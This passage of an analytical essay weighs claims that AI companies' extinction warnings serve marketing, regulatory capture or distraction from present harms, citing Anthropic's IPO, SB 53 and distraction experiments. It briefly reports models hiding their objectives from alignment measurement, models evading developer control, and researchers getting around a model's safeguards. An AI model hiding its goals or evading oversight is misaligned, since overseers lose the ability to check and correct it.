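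Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. On 18 November the company priced them at $83, above the expected range, giving it a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering, and the shares opened 34% higher the next day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

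These figures show that talk of extinction doesn't make a company impossible to sell, but they don't show that it helped. Investors may have bought because the business was growing quickly, and ignored the warnings or put up with them. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare how investors or customers respond to similar products with and without a warning, and no such comparison seems to exist. Now that Anthropic's shares trade daily, researchers could at least check how the price moves when its executives issue a new warning.

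There is also evidence that the warnings can hurt the companies. In September Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" over public dislike of AI. Within two days of Coxon's resignation, Representative Ted Lieu had renewed his call for an AI "kill switch", and Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for senators. A ban would cost the companies far more than any publicity could earn them. Semafor's business desk treated extinction as a burden on the share sale, calling it "a doozy of a risk factor" in the satirical *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

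Anthropic has also lost government business, but for a different reason. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. These losses come from enforcing safety rules against a customer, so they aren't evidence of what extinction warnings cost a company.

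The effect of a warning probably depends on the audience. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a marketing website, suggests that danger attracts people who want to feel early but repels purchasing officers, whose job is to avoid reckless suppliers. It gives no sales figures, but if it is right, a warning that helped a young company raise venture capital could become a liability once the company depended on selling software to banks.

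### Louder or quieter before a share sale

Critics disagreed about whether the companies would talk more or less about doom as their share offerings approached. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expected more of it, because the companies had enormous valuations to justify. The State of AI expected it to fade, with "existential" replaced by "enterprise-grade". It said that investors had asked founders, off the record, to stop terrifying their customers, and attributed this claim to Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. The claim is a second-hand account of anonymous requests, and no established news outlet appears to have confirmed it.

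Both predictions assume that the warnings are marketing, but they differ on whether fear was still good for business. A critic who doesn't settle that question beforehand can claim either outcome as proof. A company that sincerely believed in the danger should change its message when the evidence about AI changes. But it might also soften its tone under pressure from investors without changing its mind, so softer language would have shown that the warnings had become bad for business without showing that they were insincere.

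Anthropic kept warning about AI risk as it prepared to sell shares, contrary to The State of AI's forecast. Amodei published his call for pacing about two months before the shares went on sale, and in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These warnings fit Bode's forecast, but they also fit sincere alarm, since Amodei was responding to an acceleration in AI and to the attack on Hugging Face.

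Mills counts 69,800 words on risks in Anthropic's prospectus, against 15,600 when Meta went public. But every company that sells shares has to disclose its risks, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. Lawyers have good reason to include a danger that the company's own staff have described in public, because shareholders could sue if it were left out. A general statement that AI "could" be catastrophic does the company little harm and may protect it later, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes.

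The specific disclosures are more informative. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline" because the models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. No one would choose these details to make a product attractive. Anthropic also told investors much the same thing it had told the public, which a company that used extinction only as a slogan would have had reason to avoid.

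### From effect to purpose

Altman's remark about Mythos is good evidence that at least one head of a leading laboratory recognises the promotional value of a warning. Amodei's admission that he chose what to stress partly for its effect suggests that he thinks about this too. But people often foresee that an action will benefit them without taking it for that reason.

To prove that the warnings are meant as marketing, a critic would need evidence that a company would have kept quiet if it had nothing to gain. Internal messages that discuss extinction as a sales theme would count, as would warnings that tracked fundraising more closely than progress in AI. Luccioni and LaCroix present neither. They infer the purpose from the benefit, and they name executives, chief scientists and investors at the leading laboratories as the main source of the alarm. Yet in their introduction they cite warnings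 from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Most of these researchers and signatories have no AI product to sell, and some company founders expressed the fear before they had one.

In *Dear AI Companies*, written in mid-2026, Newport calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling" and argues that their behaviour is indefensible whether or not the warnings are sincere. If the companies believe that their products could destroy humanity, he says, they should stop building them and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

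The first half of the dilemma is a criticism of the companies' conduct and doesn't show that they are insincere. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still think, however conveniently, that careful developers should build it first.

Newport wants the companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products, explain the benefits of their tools and say that they do not intend to cause existential damage. One of his readers replied that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal them. If an AI company believes in the danger, a promise to talk only about benefits would require it to conceal that danger too.

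## The charge that warnings serve regulatory capture

Warnings about AI reach both customers and legislators, and legislators can respond with rules. The charge of regulatory capture is that AI companies want such rules because they expect to shape them to their own advantage.

Capture can happen without bribes or lies. Suppose Congress, alarmed by talk of extinction, requires a licence to release a powerful AI model and sets up an agency to issue licences. The agency has to decide how to test models, and most of the people who know how work for the leading companies. Officials ask them, and they recommend the tests they already run. The licence then costs those companies very little, while a new competitor has to build a testing department before it can sell anything. After a few years, some of the officials take better-paid jobs at the companies. Their successors hope to do the same, so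 they avoid making enemies there.

American aviation is a familiar example of regulatory capture. Airlines needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states, and in 40 years the board never let in a new major carrier, as columnist Erick Erickson recalls in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026).

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), use the term more strictly. They require that rules repeatedly serve the industry at the public's expense "by the intent and action of the industry itself", so a law that just happens to suit a big company doesn't qualify.

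Critics of AI companies use "regulatory capture" for two different complaints. Sacks and other opponents of regulation say the companies want demanding rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Critics on the left more often say the companies want weak rules that would head off strict ones or protect the companies from lawsuits. A company's opposition to a tough law counts against the first complaint and in favour of the second.

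### Bootleggers and Baptists

Laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays please both Baptists, who think people shouldn't drink on the Sabbath, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and like having no legal competition for a day. The economist Bruce Yandle used this example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) to explain how a lot of regulation comes about. The Baptists give politicians a moral reason they can repeat in public, and the bootleggers profit from the result. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other.

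Yandle's account of what industry and labour want from regulators begins with "protection from competition, from technological change" (reprinted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, 2025). He thought a carefully written rule could provide this protection while members of the public believed the rule served only them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the idea "perhaps novel but crude".

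The method a law prescribes often shows who stands to profit from it. In the 1970s American environmentalists wanted power stations to emit less sulphur, which the stations could have done by burning cleaner coal from the western states. In 1977 Congress in effect required new stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned cleaner coal. This protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur. The environmentalists were right about the pollution, but the requirement that helped the mine owners made reducing it more expensive than necessary.

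Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers theory to AI in a June 2023 manifesto. He repeated it on one of his firm's podcasts, using national Prohibition as his example (Fortune, 2023). In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source models. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has a commercial interest too, and the theory fits his own side equally well. Its Baptists are programmers who believe on principle that everyone should be able to use and alter software, and its bootleggers are investors who would lose money under strict rules.

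Two well-known computer scientists made similar accusations that October. One of them, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Hinton replied that his departure from Google didn't fit a conspiracy by big technology companies.

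Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a more careful accusation, naming Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the people attempting regulatory capture. He told Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research. In Yandle's terms, LeCun cast the three academics as Baptists and the three executives as bootleggers. His version can account for Hinton, which Ng's can't. It still needs evidence about what the executives wanted, and Hassabis denied the accusation. Meta was giving its models away at the time and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

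### Sacks against Clark

The best-known exchange about capture took place in October 2025, two weeks after California passed SB 53, an AI safety law. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that Clark wrote in the essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media, he compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

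Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) quotes both remarks in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark found the attack "perplexing". He said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

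A week later Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called "inaccurate claims". On start-ups, he replied that many were Anthropic's customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the company.

Sacks offered no evidence of a strategy, and a call for openness is an unlikely way to seek protection from competitors. His claim about start-ups is easier to check because it depends on what the laws require and whom they apply to.

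### What compliance costs a small company

As a hypothetical example, suppose every AI company, large or small, must spend $10 million a year to comply with a safety law. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue, first if the law applies to every company and then if it exempts those with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Company's annual revenue | Cost if the law applies to all | Cost with the exemption |
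|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest company would pay 500 times the share of revenue that the largest does, and would probably close. With the exemption, it pays nothing, and the heaviest burden falls on a company just above the limit, which pays 2% of its revenue, 20 times the largest company's share. The exemption therefore removes the disadvantage for start-ups but leaves mid-sized challengers with a smaller one that is unlikely to ruin them.

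SB 53 is a poor example of a law that damages start-ups. Its main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is roughly a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train such models still have some duties, including reporting serious safety incidents. A start-up that builds a product on somebody else's model isn't a frontier developer.

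The exemption weakens safety because revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model and avoid the main duties. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would have left revenue out of the definition.

Computing costs keep most companies out of this market anyway. For a company that spends $100 million on training a model, $10 million for compliance would add a tenth to the cost. In August 2026, while Sacks was accusing Amodei of wanting an AI version of the office that licenses drivers, Amodei acknowledged that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running it takes so much computing. He said he wanted rules that exempt less capable models and leave room for open ones (Fortune (2026)).

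Erickson contrasts audits with legal liability for damage. Audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily, but liability grows with the use of a product. If a company with 500 times the customers causes 500 times the harm, it pays 500 times the compensation, and the burden as a share of revenue stays the same. He observes that Amodei asks for audits in his September essay but doesn't mention product liability. Erickson also discloses that Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss the point about liability. However, a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that would already be bankrupt.

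### Stoller's charge and Trump's question

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopoly, published *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* on 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned and a day before Amodei called for pacing. Stoller (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to write their own rules and their executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic over AI". He points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, that the leading companies were probably losing money, and that they faced fierce competition from each other and from cheaper Chinese models. He thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how society governs it.

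Competition and losses would give the companies a reason to want protection, but also a reason to want no regulation at all, since slowing down does the most harm to a company that is losing money. Stoller's evidence about their finances therefore can't show which they wanted.

Stoller and the journalist David Dayen suggest on their podcast, *Organized Money*, that the companies' real fear is legal liability (Dayen and Stoller, 2026). They say that when Colorado legislators were replacing the state's AI law, large technology companies intervened at the last moment to avoid being liable for their products. This supports the complaint about weak rules. It is poor evidence about extinction warnings, because the original law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, and a company could lobby against it without mentioning extinction.

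Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same calls for regulation. He couldn't see why an industry's leaders would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in *I am the Hoax Buster*). Industries probably never want ruinous regulation, but they have often asked for regulation they could tolerate. Yandle mentions the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta setting a standard for all cloth woven in the kingdom. In 2009 Philip Morris supported the law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to challenge the best-known brand.

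Trump's question does expose a weakness in the charge, since a company can't be sure of controlling the regulator it asks for. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models. The government responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both models for every user (Fortune (2026)). The government already had these powers, so Anthropic's calls for regulation didn't cause the episode. Still, three months later Amodei asked the same administration to take a larger part in AI safety, which was a considerable risk if he was planning to capture it.

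### Which companies asked for rules

OpenAI has argued both for and against regulation. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper about the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, which puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Time magazine, which obtained the paper, reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. In May 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. About a week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat.

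Altman's request for licences is the best single piece of evidence that a leading company wanted demanding rules, since licensing can keep competitors out. But in May 2025 he told senators that making companies get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous". OpenAI changed course again in September 2026, when it supported mandatory national safety requirements (Willies, 2026, *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model*). It also called for international technical standards led by the US (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

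California's SB 1047 tested the charge better than a speech could, because the 2024 bill could have become law. It would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state sue them. If the leading companies had wanted a law to hold back smaller rivals, they could have supported this one. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

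SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is milder. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch. Critics of the companies disagree on whether such a law is a sign of capture. Two weeks after Newsom signed it, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Willies, who fears that talk of extinction could lead to rules only the largest companies can afford, recommends SB 53 as a model. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls it "relatively light touch" and argues that Amodei should be pressing for much stronger rules if he believes what he says.

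Other big technology companies have rarely used the fear of extinction. In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely surveyed their leaders' statements for his Obsolete Newsletter and found that Musk was the only current head of a big technology company to explicitly call AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AI matching human abilities, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the danger "overhyped". Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings, with LeCun there to support Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. He evidently expected the warnings to lead to rules he wouldn't like.

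This is strong evidence against Ng's claim that large technology companies spread the fear to protect themselves. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's claim, which concerns three laboratories whose interests differ from those of a company that sells chips or advertising.

Anthropic has sought rules most consistently, and critics disagree about whether it seeks too much or too little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control. In a Hacker News discussion of the same name, readers accused Anthropic, as the market leader, of trying to use the state to keep out competitors, especially open-source ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety advocate who publishes a weekly review of AI news, described the essay in *AI #173* as "soft-pedaling".

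In October Anthropic circulated its own federal bill. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) quotes these terms from Politico and calls the bill "a bad joke".

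A threshold that high would rarely affect a start-up, so this part of the bill would do little to keep competitors out. Merchant's suspicion that it is too weak is more plausible. A weak federal law helps the leading companies most when it overrides stricter state laws, so whether a bill overrides them is a better guide to regulatory capture than how alarming its supporters sound.

### Rules that would favour the leaders

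Some safety rules would favour the leading companies far more than SB 53 does. A licensing agency could demand tests that only those companies know how to run. A rule requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model would effectively ban open models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Anthropic and OpenAI could comply because they sell access to models they keep on their own computers.

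An agreement among competitors to slow down is the most suspicious case. If every company improves its models at the same limited rate, the leader keeps its lead. American antitrust law restricts such agreements, which is why Amodei wants government help with them. Sacks answered his essay by telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from the opposite political side, calls the request for an exemption "a ruse", though it too sets out a way to hold safety talks. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned in September that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026)). As a shareholder he would profit from weaker competition, which makes his warning more credible than one from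 a rival.

Yet executives who sincerely feared a catastrophe would also ask for such an agreement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone, because their rivals would overtake them. The request alone therefore doesn't show whether executives are sincerely afraid or want a cartel, though its terms might. According to Mills, a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt only the sharing of information about threats, which would do little to help companies divide up a market. An exemption for private talks about how quickly each company may release products would help them do so much more, unless officials attended and newer companies could take part.

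### Capture by people who mean it

Yandle's Baptists sincerely supported regulation that bootleggers profited from. In AI, one person can play both roles. An executive may sincerely fear extinction and think his own company's safety tests are the best available. If he recommends that Congress make those tests compulsory, he is giving honest advice that would also hurt his competitors.

Sincerity may even make capture easier. Officials are wary of lobbyists, but they tend to trust a worried expert who clearly means what he says. The legal scholar James Kwak describes a related process, "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they respect its people and spend time with them. Something like this happened at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A review it commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors, who worked inside the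 large banks, had become too deferential to them.

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as an example, and Sacks objected that METR was already "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Whether or not that is fair to METR, evaluators who spend years among Anthropic's researchers could come to share the company's view of the danger and the remedy. This could happen even if Amodei is sincere. Paying the evaluators from public funds and moving them regularly between companies might prevent it.

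## The charge that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to the harms AI causes now. For example, a senator who spends the morning on superintelligence can't spend it on the case of a man wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Unlike the charges of marketing and capture, the hypothesis doesn't require anyone to profit, and a sincere warning could do as much damage as a cynical one. Some critics add that AI companies cause the distraction on purpose, which is a claim about motive and needs its own evidence.

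### From the pause letter to the tobacco comparison

The charge came within days of the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, complained that the letter ignored exploited workers, data taken without payment, the rapid spread of fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and they blamed longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among our most important moral tasks. They asked for rules that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. By June, Gebru had gone further, accusing people who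 had invested heavily in AI companies of using talk of an existential threat as a diversion.

The same month, the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that the talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

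Hanna and Bender gave more detail that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Their example of distraction was the voluntary promises that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, which they called toothless and said hinted at an apocalypse instead of stressing real dangers. They also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer questions at random, and denied that the models could reason. That comparison looks much weaker after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the harms they list don't depend on the comparison. Bender was still making the charge of distraction in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies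 were in effect saying "look over here", according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

A month earlier AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, had compared the AI industry with tobacco. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss how to respond to the evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings, and other industries copied them. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies have found a new way to draw attention away from present harm, by pointing to a much larger future harm. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of catastrophe.

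Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Before 2023, he writes, policymakers used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. He says she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

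The sequence doesn't show that the talk of extinction caused the weakening. The fear was not new to governments in 2023. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discussed superintelligent machines escaping human control and concluded that the worry should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril's precedent is also weak. He says Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary system of passenger capsules, in 2013 to stop California's high-speed railway, but the state began building the railway two years later.

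Some technology executives have themselves argued that extinction talk is a distraction. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions draw attention away from more immediate problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. If such talk reliably protected AI companies from regulation, these executives would have had little reason to object.

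### Price's reply to Nature

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, thinks Nature's editors forgot an elementary rule of safety. The rule, roughly as Price (2024) states it in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has about one serious accident per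 10 million flights. To set the danger aside, someone would have to be that sure it isn't real, and he doesn't believe Nature's editors could have been.

One objection is that the rule forbids almost everything, because anyone can invent a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price answers that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. But those estimates are personal judgments, so his reply works only for readers who give them some weight, and Gebru and Bender give them none.

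Price's rule is also about whether the risk of extinction deserves attention, while the distraction hypothesis is about whether that attention reduces help for people already harmed. A reader could accept that the risk deserves attention and still believe that each headline about extinction means less help for the wrongly arrested man. Price would have society work on both kinds of risk and admits that time and money are limited. How much anyone should give to each depends on how likely the catastrophe is, so much of the disagreement over distraction is about that likelihood. If the danger is a fantasy, any hour a legislator spends on it is wasted, but if the odds are 1 in 10, several years might be too few.

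### Four alleged effects

The paper that summarised Nature's editorial also rebuilds the whole charge as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
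2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the reasoning. The paper considers three questions about each effect, and the table summarises its answers.

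| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. | Not necessarily. Money can support work on both kinds of risk. |
| Executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and others also signed the extinction statement. | More likely their wealth and existing power do. | It could, but the warnings also strengthen the case for regulation. |
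| Companies turn discussion towards the future | Little evidence. Google withdrew an image generator over biased pictures. | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff reporting risks to regulators. | Somewhat, if a company also played down current harms. |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws against deepfakes. | Doubtful. Its governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. | In principle, yes. |

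The answer about politicians is the most convincing. California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on fake content in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, which is the opposite of what the charge predicts. The answer about companies is the weakest, because Google's apology shows that a company reacts to public embarrassment but is little evidence of which subjects its lobbyists raise in private. The answer about executives also misses part of the complaint. Critics object to what these men talk about as well as to their prominence, and the fact that they were already rich and powerful doesn't explain their choice of subject.

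The paper disputes the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum because worry about one danger from AI can make people look for others. It concedes that some distraction may still occur.

A critic could reject all four effects and still conclude that extinction talk distracts from present harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers who doubt the danger, argues that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what matters. A dramatic subject can therefore draw attention from a dull one even if no company intends it. This is the most plausible mechanism anyone has offered. If it is right, people who read about extinction should care less about everything else, which researchers can test.

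### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 on people recruited online: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

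Each experiment had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment used all three measures.

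The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
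| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so at that threshold they could expect three or four false discoveries by chance even if none were true. The adjusted P values correct for this.

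Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other, a fall of 0.42 in the second study, is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Its adjusted P value only just misses the significance threshold, and the fall did not recur in the larger third study. But the second study was the only one with British participants, so the third study's American sample can't entirely rule the result out. Together, the experiments give no consistent sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

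Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, responded to the study by publicly saying he had been wrong about extinction talk distracting from present harms, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, despite their reluctance to work together.

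The experiments test a fairly mild form of the hypothesis. The control group read nothing, so the experiments don't show what happens when a story about extinction replaces another on a front page, such as one about wrongful arrests. Participants could also rate one worry higher without rating another lower, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. And five headlines are far less exposure than three years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, research money and regulators' attention.

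### Agendas, grants and newspaper space

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites work by Grunewald, the source of the earliest figures on institutions. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the safety camp. In late 2023 he looked for signs that the extinction warnings of that spring had hurt people who work on present harms. Google searches for these people and their organisations had mostly held steady or risen, and several of the best known had gained Twitter followers faster than before.

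Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation in existential risk searches was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and an equal rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. He called this weak evidence, since something he hadn't measured could have affected both kinds of search.

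Funding for work on present harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, raising the annual sum from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, though, so they may have decided on some of this funding before the warnings.

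A more basic problem is that rising totals rule out a collapse but can't show whether anyone lost a share. ChatGPT had made nearly everything to do with AI more popular, so work on present harms could grow quickly and still get less attention than it would have without the talk of extinction.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures that do show shares. It examines 684 proposed and adopted federal documents about AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. An AI model sorted the documents by the risks they discuss, and one document could cover several.

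| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 |
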